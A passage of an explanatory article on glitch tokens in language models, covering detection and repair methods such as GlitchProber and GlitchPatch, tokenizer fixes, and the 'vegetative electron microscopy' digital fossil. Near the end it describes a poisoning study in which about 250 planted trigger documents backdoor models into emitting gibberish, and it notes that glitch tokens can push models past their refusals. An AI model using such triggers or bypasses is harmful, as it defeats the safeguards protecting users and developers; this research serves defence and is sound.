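Zhang, Bai and colleagues instead recorded two sets of values inside a model while it processed a token. These were the attention weights, which determine how much a position draws on earlier ones, and the values in the layers' other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Llama 2, the differences between normal and glitch tokens were largest in the later layers.

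GlitchProber uses these differences to detect glitch tokens. It picks 10% of the vocabulary at random, prompts the model to repeat each of these tokens and records the model's internal values. This produces too many numbers to compare directly, so it reduces them to 75 per token with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. It then trains a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of labelled examples.

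For each remaining token, the model only has to process the prompt once, without writing an answer, and the classifier predicts whether the token is a glitch token. If the classifier flags the token, the program asks the model to repeat it and reports it only if the model fails. This check guarantees 100% precision because the study defines a glitch token as one the model fails to repeat.

| Model | Vocabulary | Minutes to test every token | Minutes with GlitchHunter | Minutes with GlitchProber | Recall of GlitchProber |
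|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32,000 | 620 | 74 | 62 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32,000 | 651 | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 64,000 | 974 | 825 | 141 | 60% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 151,936 | 2,228 | 721 | 93 | 63% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 256,000 | 3,575 | 681 | 97 | 62% |

GlitchProber saves the most time on large vocabularies but misses more than a third of the glitch tokens on average. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.78 in the main comparison and 0.86 in the study's summary. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.86 requires a recall of about 75%, which is close to GlitchProber's recall on Llama 2 when it sampled 30% of the vocabulary.

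Larger samples improve recall less than one would expect. When GlitchProber sampled 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary, recall rose only to 78%. Testing the sample directly should already find about 70% of the glitch tokens, so the classifier probably added only about 8 percentage points.

GlitchHunter had a recall of 30% on Llama-2-7b-chat in this study, compared with 65% in its own evaluation. The two studies measured recall against different lists of glitch tokens. Li and colleagues' figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in this model, while Zhang, Bai and colleagues counted 6,425. Recall figures are therefore comparable only between studies that define a glitch token in the same way.

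### Following the model's uncertainty

A model that has learned little about a token may be unsure how to repeat it. GlitchMiner, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and pⱼ is the probability the model assigns to token *j* being next. If the model is certain, the entropy is 0. It is about 0.37 for the earlier example with probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.08%, and 1.10 for three equally likely tokens.

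Calculating the entropy for every token would require a run of the model for each one. GlitchMiner avoids most of these runs by using the gradient, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding changed slightly. From a token with embedding *e*, it estimates the entropy for another token with embedding *e′* as follows:

H(e′) ≈ H(e) + ∇H(e) · (e′ − e)

Suppose the entropy at the current token is 2.0. If the dot product is 0.7 for one neighbour and −0.4 for another, their estimated entropies are 2.7 and 1.6, so the first neighbour is the better candidate. One gradient is enough to rank many neighbours, because each estimate takes only a dot product.

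The formula assumes that entropy changes linearly, which is reasonable only over short distances. GlitchMiner therefore limits each step to tokens near the current one, tests the most promising and continues from there. Wu and colleagues compared it with other methods on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among each method's first 1,000 and 2,000 candidates. This measures how well a method uses a limited number of tests, but not what share of all glitch tokens it would eventually find.

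*GlitchMiner*, in its 2026 AAAI version, argues that methods based on patterns in embeddings or internal activity can miss glitch tokens that don't fit those patterns. Searching for uncertain predictions can miss glitch tokens too, because a model can be confidently wrong. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", text-davinci-003 gave "dist" a probability of 99.8%. The entropy of that prediction is below 0.04, out of a maximum of 10.8 for the model's vocabulary, so the best-known glitch token looks normal by this measure.

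### Repetition, spelling and length

GlitchQuiz tests how a model handles a token, using Li and colleagues' three tasks with more varied prompts. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) modelled it on how people learn a language and report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that it outperforms earlier detection methods.

*GlitchPatch* applies the same three tasks and classifies a token as a glitch token if the model gets any of them wrong. For "rastructure", a piece of "infrastructure" that is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, a model has to return exactly "rastructure", list its letters in order and answer that it has 11 characters. If a token contains only part of a character, the model has to list and count its bytes instead.

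By this standard, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% of the vocabulary, in Qwen3.8-27B, and 19.50%, in Mistral-7B.

### Why the published shares differ

These shares are many times larger than Land and Bartolo's, even for similar models. The table compares results for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, though the version of Mistral differs between studies.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
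|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every prompt | 20 (0.06%) | 53 (0.17%) |
| Li and colleagues | An error in any of three tasks | about 2,300 (7.2%) | about 1,020 (3.2%) |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | An error in one repetition task | 6,425 (20.1%) | about 2,780 (8.7%) |
| Tang and colleagues | An error in any of three tasks | | 6,240 (19.5%) |

The threshold probably accounts for most of the difference. At temperature 0, a model fails to repeat a token whenever another token scores higher. If the right token has a probability of 40% and a wrong one has 45%, the model fails the ordinary test, but the right token's probability is still 40 times Land and Bartolo's threshold. Their prompts also show the model many copies of the token, which makes a failure less likely.

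The spelling and length tasks increase the totals but cannot explain the gap. In the ten models Tang and colleagues tested, the repetition task alone flags 6.8% to 9.6% of the vocabulary. Adding the spelling task raises the range to 9.5% to 13.8%, and all three tasks together flag 11.9% to 19.5%.

The wording of a request also matters. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found more glitch tokens in Llama 2 with a repetition task alone than Li and colleagues did with three tasks. The first group's prompt was just a question, while Li and colleagues began the model's answer with words such as "Here is the repeated string" and included worked examples for tokens without letters. These additions leave the model fewer ways to make a mistake.

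The studies also differ in which tokens they test. Land and Bartolo exclude tokens that contain partial characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces, while Tang and colleagues test the whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo also noticed that models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens, so scoring that requires an exact match can count normal tokens as failures.

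A share of 15% therefore doesn't mean that 15% of the vocabulary behaves like " SolidGoldMagikarp", but many of these tokens may still cause practical problems. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 flagged tokens from each of five models on three everyday tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text and completing a name in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. One would need the failure rate for normal tokens on the same tasks to judge how many of these failures are due to the flagged tokens.

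### Do counting errors reveal a faulty token?

Among the tokens that Tang and colleagues flagged, 15% to 29% failed only the length task. The researchers argue that these failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, because the models gave the correct length for at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary. If the models were bad at counting characters in general, one might expect them to fail far more often.

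This argument is not conclusive, because a general weakness in counting need not affect all tokens equally. A model could give the correct lengths of short, common words but make errors on long or unusual strings. It would then pass the test for most of the vocabulary without having learned to count reliably.

The tests provide evidence against the argument. A token that fails only the length task has passed the spelling task, so the model can list the token's letters in order. It still gives the wrong number of letters, which suggests a problem with counting.

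Comparing models of different sizes supports this explanation. The Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary, as do the Gemma 4 models. The table below, calculated from Tang and colleagues' counts, shows how the failures change from the smaller model to the larger one.

| Failure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
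| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

In both families, the larger model has about half as many length-only failures as the smaller one, or fewer, but almost as many repetition failures. A larger model seems to be much better at counting characters but only slightly better at repeating difficult tokens, so length-only failures are poor evidence of a faulty token.

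Spelling errors are harder to interpret. *The "spelling miracle"*, an essay on GPT-3's spelling, discusses research into how models learn about letters, which they never receive directly. One proposed source of this knowledge is variation in how a tokenizer splits words. If a word sometimes appears as one token and sometimes as smaller pieces, the model can learn how the two are related. It has few chances to do this with a rare token, so a spelling error can reflect both the general difficulty of spelling and a lack of training on that token.

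A fairer test would compare each suspicious token with normal tokens of the same length and type. If the model miscounts both equally often, the error is not evidence that the suspicious token is abnormal. Repetition is the most informative of the three tasks for finding tokens that a model cannot read.

### Models that only accept prompts

Many commercial models do not have public weights, so outsiders cannot use vector-based indicators, classifiers of internal activity or gradient-based searches. They can still send prompts, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, but testing about 100,000 tokens five times on each of three tasks takes roughly 1.5 million requests per model.

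It takes less work to test tokens that are already known to fail in other models with a similar vocabulary. OpenAI has published its tokenizers, and several open models use its cl100k vocabulary or an extension of it. Land and Bartolo took tokens that had failed in those models, such as " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative", and tested them on OpenAI's models. All the models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

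Anthropic had released a tokenizer for Claude 2 but no weights. Land and Bartolo searched its vocabulary for likely leftover fragments, such as "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

To test suspected glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo put them in a list of "passwords" in a short Python program. They asked the model to put each password on its own line without changing it, because otherwise the program would break. They found that this prompt produced fewer false alarms than others, probably because it gives the model no reason to correct or explain an odd string.

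The same test can give clues about a model's origin. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits leaked evidence that it was derived from Llama 2 70B. The "large" model sometimes answered with control tokens that Mistral later confirmed were in another of its models' tokenizers.

If a company keeps its vocabulary secret, outsiders cannot list the tokens to test, but they can try strings that fail in other models. Tang and colleagues report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that the harmful effects of glitch tokens can carry over to models with different tokenizers, including commercial ones. They informed nine companies of their findings, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. But a string that causes no errors proves little, because the secret tokenizer may split it into ordinary pieces. The company can run all the tests on its own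 model, including the ones that need the weights.

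## How glitch tokens are repaired, and why vocabularies keep them

Glitch tokens are easiest to remove before the model is trained, because nothing depends on the vocabulary yet. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training text, and to process text in exactly the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it. Carriage returns and special tokens that appear as plain text need particular care. Developers should then check the finished tokenizer for unreachable tokens. A small test run before the full training run can show which tokens are still under-trained.

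They also suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. If each page could add at most one, the thirty mentions of "xqz" on a single page would no longer make it a token.

Leftover fragments such as "ug" in the toy vocabulary need a different remedy. The method in *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) drops a token during tokenizer training if a new merge absorbs a large enough share of its occurrences. Merging "p" and "ug" into "pug", for example, absorbs all five remaining occurrences of "ug", so the method drops "ug" from the vocabulary. *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) keeps such fragments as intermediate steps for the tokenizer but does not count them towards the vocabulary's size.

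After tokenizer training, the method in *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) counts how often each token still occurs in the text once all the merges have been applied. It hides the rare tokens from the model and gives their places to tokens from further merges. In the paper's toy example, "ug" has a count of zero after six merges. The tokenizer would still use "ug" to build "hug" and "pug", but "bug" would reach the model as "b", "u" and "g". At one threshold, Shao's vocabularies encoded text in about 0.3% fewer tokens than ordinary BPE vocabularies of the same size. This small saving does not measure how well a model handles the tokens.

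None of these methods would have kept out " SolidGoldMagikarp", because they count tokens in the text used to train the tokenizer, where the name was common. A developer could catch both usernames and fragments by running the tokenizer over the model's final training text, counting each token, and dropping the rare ones before creating the embedding table.

### Why a released vocabulary rarely changes

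After training, the vocabulary is much harder to change. Renumbering the tokens would match them to the wrong rows of the model's tables, and the model's layers were trained on text split in a particular way. Fine-tuned versions of the model and the software that runs it also rely on the existing token IDs. Tang and colleagues note that most providers run a fixed copy of a model in systems they have already tested, and an internal change can invalidate that testing.

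A developer can delete a token without renumbering the others, but longer tokens built from it may become unreachable. Removing the rarest tokens from a vocabulary would cause this problem because it would take out many intermediate ones. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a way to prune a trained model's vocabulary by removing only tokens that take part in no further merge. In the toy vocabulary, this method could remove "pug" at once, but "ug" only after "pug", "hug" and "hugs" were gone. It could easily remove a username that is not part of any longer token, but it would have to keep a leftover fragment until all the longer tokens built from it were removed.

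New models often inherit old tokens. Meta's Llama 3 added 28,000 tokens to OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, and Alibaba's Qwen extended the same vocabulary to more than 150,000. Land and Bartolo confirmed that " ForCanBeConverted", a token from cl100k, is under-trained in both families. Meta's additions also included under-trained tokens, such as "krvldkf".

Developers usually replace a model's vocabulary only when they release a new model. Anthropic apparently did this with Claude 3, as did OpenAI with GPT-4o, whose new vocabulary introduced the gambling slogans. Correcting the tokenizer's settings is easier for a model that is already public. Google released such a correction for Gemma after Land and Bartolo reported that its tokenizer split special tokens for HTML tags into pieces.

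More training can also help. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 1,020 in version 0.3, which has nearly the same vocabulary. The paper attributes such improvements to larger and broader training data.

Developers may also see little reason to act, because most prompts contain no glitch tokens. Even with their broad definition, Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in only 1.9% of the questions from four common benchmarks, although the share was 7.6% for programming tasks.

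### Repairs inside the model

The obvious repair is to train the model on the tokens it missed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 requests to repeat a string. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give, and its success rate on programming tasks fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its glitch tokens, its MMLU score fell less, from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the damage depends on how developers train the model.

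GlitchProber, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues also use for detection, corrects the model's internal values while the model processes a glitch token, without changing its weights. It first runs a sample of normal tokens and identifies neurons (single values in the MLPs) that are active for more than 99% of them and neurons that are inactive for all of them. When the prompt contains a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant to the values of the neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive by another constant. It calculates both constants from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens. In Llama 2, it makes these changes in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

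On average, this repaired 50.06% of the glitch tokens in five models. The corrections are the same for every glitch token, so they cannot supply missing information about a particular one. They can help only if the model has learned something about the token and the abnormal activity interferes with using it. They can also do harm, as in Fan and colleagues' tests, where GlitchProber lowered Yi-6B-Chat's score on school mathematics problems from 40.7% to 11.2%.

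GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues' *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens and requires no training. In their later comparison of repair methods, Tang and colleagues used one to ten neighbours, tried blending proportions in steps of 0.1, and kept the edit only if the model then behaved correctly. The edit does not slow the model down, but in a model with tied embeddings it also changes the token's output vector.

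Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner trains an adapter, a small addition to the weights, and switches it on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. With their settings, a weight matrix W in the MLP becomes

W′ = W + g · AB

A and B are the trained matrices, and the gate *g* is 1 if the prompt contains a glitch token and 0 otherwise. A has four columns and B has four rows, so the adapter for a Llama 2 matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers has 60,416 numbers, compared with 45 million in the matrix itself. GlitchCleaner puts two such adapters in each of ten layers, which adds about 1.2 million numbers, or 0.02% of the model.

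The adapter turns on only when the prompt contains a glitch token, so the model handles other prompts exactly as before. When it is on, it applies to the whole prompt, including the normal tokens. Fan and colleagues trained it on requests to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the right answers, and report that it repaired 86.88% of them on average. The test seems to use the same tokens and wording as the training, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of request. They also trained separate versions for spelling and length, which repaired more than 90% of the failures in Llama 2.

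### Splitting the token

A repair can also change the tokens a model receives instead of the model itself. In an example from Tang and colleagues, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and a model described a game about building forts instead of a library of icons. Adding a space in the middle split the string into normal tokens, and the model gave the relevant answer. But the space also changes the text, so this repair is no use if the string is a variable name that has to stay as it is.

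One way to split the token without changing the text is to delete the merge rule that creates it. Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens in two models, and both ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens (36.82%), but about 10,300 normal tokens then failed the tests. In Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed about 12,000 (40.73%), but about 14,200 normal tokens then failed.

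Many of the deleted rules also help to build normal tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but "Infrastructure" is a normal one. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" by merging two pieces into "rastructure" and then joining the result to the start of the word. Without the rule for "rastructure", the model receives the start of the word and the two pieces as three separate tokens, and it fails the tests that it passed with the single token.

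Deleting rules further back does not solve this. When Tang and colleagues also removed the rules for the pieces, the share of fixed tokens fell to 33.14% in Llama and rose to 44.23% in Qwen. When they went one level further, the share rose in Llama and fell in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew at every step in both models.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a split

GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues' own method, does not change the merge rules. The tokenizer splits the text as usual, and a separate program then replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell the same bytes. "Infrastructure" has its own ID, so the program does not replace it.

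GlitchPatch chooses the replacements in advance. It can use any normal tokens in the vocabulary, including combinations that the tokenizer itself would never produce. If "ra", "structure", "rast" and "ructure" are all normal tokens, for example, it can split "rastructure" in at least two ways. It compares the splits with 12 test prompts and gives each one a score, called its utility:

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02 · E/8

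F is the number of prompts the model failed with the glitch token but passes with the split. R is the number it passed before the split but now fails, and P is the total number it passed before the split. E is the number of extra tokens, at most 8.

Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the glitch token. Splitting it into two tokens fixes 6 of the failures and breaks nothing, so the split's utility is 0.5 − 0.0025, or about 0.50. Splitting it into four tokens fixes 7 failures but breaks one prompt that had passed, so the utility is 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.0075, or about 0.08. GlitchPatch selects the two-token split because a new error lowers utility at least twice as much as a repaired error raises it.

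Running every prompt on every possible split would take too long, so the search narrows them down:

1. It treats the positions between bytes as points and every normal token that fits as a link between two points. Each path from start to end is a possible split.
2. It estimates how risky each path is from how often the model fails short tests on the individual tokens and on neighbouring pairs, and keeps the eight best paths.
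3. It discards any path with which the model fails a basic repetition, spelling or length test. It then calculates the utility of the rest and picks the highest, provided that it is above 0.05.
4. It tests the winner on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and does not try the runner-up.

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with the three internal methods on ten models. The table shows the share of glitch tokens that each method fixed, for five of the models and on average.

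| Model | Glitch tokens | GlitchPatch | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchProber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15,878 | 91.04% | 78.48% | 65.03% | 30.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 85.00% | 68.07% | 59.16% | 21.29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 | 87.50% | 74.02% | 60.48% | 27.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 6,240 | 81.46% | 67.45% | 53.04% | 20.96% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48,287 | 80.50% | 59.12% | 51.77% | 12.35% |
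| Mean of ten models | | 85.10% | 70.73% | 58.39% | 24.63% |
| Mean, only tokens that fail repetition | | 82.2% | 68.3% | 56.1% | 22.9% |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens from 14.88% of the vocabulary to 2.27%. GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber did much worse in this comparison than in their own studies, which reported averages of 86.88% and 50.06%. Those averages cover only repetition, but this does not explain the gap, because both methods score even lower in this comparison when only repetition counts. The cause may be the newer models, the different prompts or the way Tang and colleagues set up the two methods.

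No normal token failed after the repair. This follows from the design, since GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token and the test presents each token separately. Tang and colleagues also ran a better check, which tested whether splitting a glitch token affects how models read the words around it. They asked three models about other parts of sentences that contained a glitch token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

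Most of the improvement comes from choosing a split for each token individually. When Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token's ID with the two pieces from its last merge, they fixed only 38% to 44% of the tokens in three models. Restricting the search to pieces from the merge history lowered GlitchPatch's result on Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

The benefit is smaller in everyday tasks. In answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code, five models' average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. GlitchCleaner, the next best method, reached 57.9%. Glitch tokens can also lead a model to give unsafe answers it would otherwise refuse to give, and the repairs make this less common.

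In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5%) cannot be replaced, because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell. For another 5.6%, even the best split did not improve the model's answers enough. Tokens with more possible splits were easier to repair, and GlitchPatch fixed 98.7% of those with more than 50 splits.

### Why models accept an unusual split

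GlitchPatch depends on models correctly processing token sequences that their tokenizers would never produce. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the questions into random smaller tokens or single characters, without changing the text. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
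|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller, which may be one reason splitting every glitch token into characters is a poor repair. GlitchPatch also changes much less of the text than these tests did, because it leaves the words around a glitch token unchanged.

All three models in the table are assistants. Base models responded to such text with nonsense such as "haviin", although they recognised the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to repeat oddly split words, the base model got 90.8% right and the assistant 92.0%. Neither could reliably tell an odd split from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models treat the text as full of typing errors. The base model continues in the same style, while the assistant has learned to answer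 fluently however the question is written.

The assistants acquire this ability in supervised fine-tuning, where markers separate the question from the answer. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without these markers. Common English words made up 79% of its output with the markers and 7% without. GlitchPatch's results also come from assistants, so they may not apply to base models.

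Splitting text into smaller pieces can even improve some answers. Llama 3.1 counted letters correctly in 73.5% of cases when it received single characters, compared with 66.5% for normal tokens. GlitchPatch may therefore fix some spelling and length errors because smaller pieces make these tasks easier for any word. Its 82.2% result for tokens that fail repetition is better evidence that it repairs faulty tokens.

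### Limits of a replacement table

GlitchPatch's replacements fit only one version of one model, so the search has to run again if the developer fine-tunes the model or updates its vocabulary. The search takes 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, depending on the model. The replacements slow the model down by less than 0.1% on average. Only someone who runs the model can install them, because users of a commercial service normally send text and don't control the token IDs.

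The replacements also change only the model's input. When OpenAI's models added gambling strings to their answers, the prompts usually contained no such token to replace. A provider would instead have to block certain output tokens before the program picks one. *Language Confusion Gate* describes a filter of this kind for models that mix languages by mistake. A small added component predicts which groups of languages fit the text and blocks tokens from other languages when necessary, without changing the model.

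Such a filter might keep an Armenian word out of an English message, but it would not remove a Chinese slogan from a Chinese chat title. A provider could block the slogans entirely, but if the model failed to produce a control token, another wrong token could appear instead.

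## A nonsense phrase learned from scanned papers

Language models can also reproduce nonsense made up entirely of ordinary tokens. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", the name of a laboratory technique that does not exist. Scanning electron microscopy is a real and very common technique that makes images by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. Bacteriologists use "vegetative" to describe growing cells, as opposed to dormant spores.

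Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase through old journals, Iranian research papers and the answers of several models. They call it a digital fossil, an error in source text that models learn and keep reproducing.

### From a scanned page to 22 papers

The oldest known source is a pair of papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its pages in two columns. The software that turned the scanned pages into text read across the gap between the columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces the page from 1959, where the left column discusses the "vegetative cell wall" and the right column describes an experiment that used electron microscopy.

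The phrase has a second, unrelated origin. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" (*rubeshi*) and "vegetative" (*ruyeshi*) differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used "vegetative electron microscopy" in their English captions and abstracts. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a translation error.

A Russian chemist seems to have been the first to remark on the phrase, in November 2022, after finding it in a paper about removing ibuprofen from waste water. The chemist pointed it out on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found more examples, most with authors from Iran. Investigators treat such odd phrases as a possible sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell authorship of them. The ibuprofen paper matched a Farsi advertisement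 on Telegram that had offered authorship for sale.

By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, after an investigation of many articles found compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. MDPI corrected another paper, changing "vegetative" to "scanning". Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the passage was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

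### The completion test

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers and seeing whether they continued with the nonsense phrase or something more sensible. The table adds each model's size and training text to the results. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Released | Parameters in largest version | Training text | Gave the phrase |
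|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 0.34 billion | Wikipedia and books | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Web pages linked from Reddit | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Mostly Common Crawl | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |

Common Crawl is a free archive of billions of web pages. Snoswell and colleagues concluded by elimination that it is the most likely source, based on what they know about the models' training text. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* adds that they could draw this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. Many other companies also use the archive, which could explain the result for Claude. The archive holds millions of gigabytes, and Snoswell and colleagues note that most researchers outside large companies lack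 the computing power to work with it.

The date of the contamination is less certain than it appears in the table. Witzenberger told Freethink that the phrase appears only from GPT-3 onwards, which would put it in OpenAI's training text by 2020. But OpenAI withdrew its GPT-3 models in January 2024, more than a year before the article came out. The published screenshot shows a later model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose 17 most likely completions all contain the phrase and are 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. If the team tested only GPT-3.5, the phrase may have entered the training text after 2020, and the list of sources in the GPT-3 paper is weaker evidence that it came from Common Crawl.

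The group described its test in an article for general readers, which omits the number of snippets and where each one stopped. The stopping point affects how hard the test is. Almost any model would continue "vegetative electron" with "microscopy", but a snippet that stops before "vegetative" is a much harder test. GPT-2's failure suggests that the snippets were not the easy kind. QUT's *'Digital Fossils' Behind Bizarre AI Glitch in Scientific Papers*, a notice from the group's university, refers only to the same article. The group does not seem to have published a fuller paper since, and nobody seems to have run the test on models from 2025 or 2026.

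### Why models remember repeated text

If a model gives "electron" a probability *p* of 0.01% after "vegetative", the pretraining penalty, −ln *p*, is 9.2. At 50%, the penalty is 0.7. Each time the training program processes a copy of the faulty page, it can lower the penalty by raising this probability.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much text models can recall word for word. They tested the GPT-Neo family, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, on about 500,000 sequences from the Pile. They gave a model the start of each sequence and had it output the most likely token at each step. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

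Recall depended on three things:

- **Repetition.** Models rarely recalled sequences that occurred only a few times in the Pile. Between 2 and 900 copies, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 helped about as much as going from 100 to 200.
- **Size.** A model with ten times as many parameters recalled 19 percentage points more of the sequences.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, recalled 33% of the sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

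These percentages are high because the sample contains far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the effects of repetition and model size, and adds that models memorise complex passages less readily than simple ones when there are few copies. A three-word phrase is also much shorter than 50 tokens, so it may need fewer copies than Carlini and colleagues' figures suggest.

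Model size complicates the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the largest GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. If the trend continues beyond the sizes that Carlini and colleagues tested, that difference alone adds about 38 percentage points to recall. GPT-2 might therefore have failed the completion test even if the scans had been in its training text. A fairer comparison would use models of the same size, some trained on Common Crawl and some not. Researchers could also give the snippets to an open model such as Olmo and count how often the phrase occurs in its published training text.

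A model can also complete a sequence correctly without having memorized it. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection. The GPT-2 models completed about 6% of the sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the 6% were number sequences, repetitions or common phrases. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of sequences that a model still completed after researchers had removed them from its training text. One is a numbered list of articles and another a university course list, in which each entry largely repeats the one before.

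"Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't continue such a pattern, so memorization is the more likely explanation. Still, a snippet that already jumbles two columns might lead a large model to produce more jumbled text. As a control, researchers could jumble text from other two-column papers, using only passages that have never been online in jumbled form, and see whether the models complete them with equally odd phrases.

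### How few copies are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much bad text it takes to change a model's behaviour. It covers deliberate attacks, in which someone plants documents on the web so that a developer will train on them.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (a fixed string that the attacker chooses) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from OpenAI's o200k vocabulary. The documents were meant to train a model to write normally until it encounters the trigger and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into each model's training text.

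The attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text. It succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, which was trained on the standard amount of text for its size. The smallest model's share was about 20 times as large, but the result was similar.

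This makes it more plausible that a large model could pick up a rare phrase from a few hundred faulty pages among hundreds of billions of tokens. In these experiments, adding more clean text did not protect the larger models.

The figure of 250 is not a threshold for digital fossils, however. The planted documents all trained the same behavior, and each contained hundreds of junk tokens, whereas a scanned paper may contain the faulty phrase only once among thousands of normal words. The tasks also differ, because a model can produce gibberish from any random tokens but needs particular words to reproduce a phrase. Nobody has published a count of how often the two scanned papers occur in any model's training text. Two papers can yield many copies if several websites host them and a crawler collects the same pages repeatedly.

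### Good tokens in the wrong order

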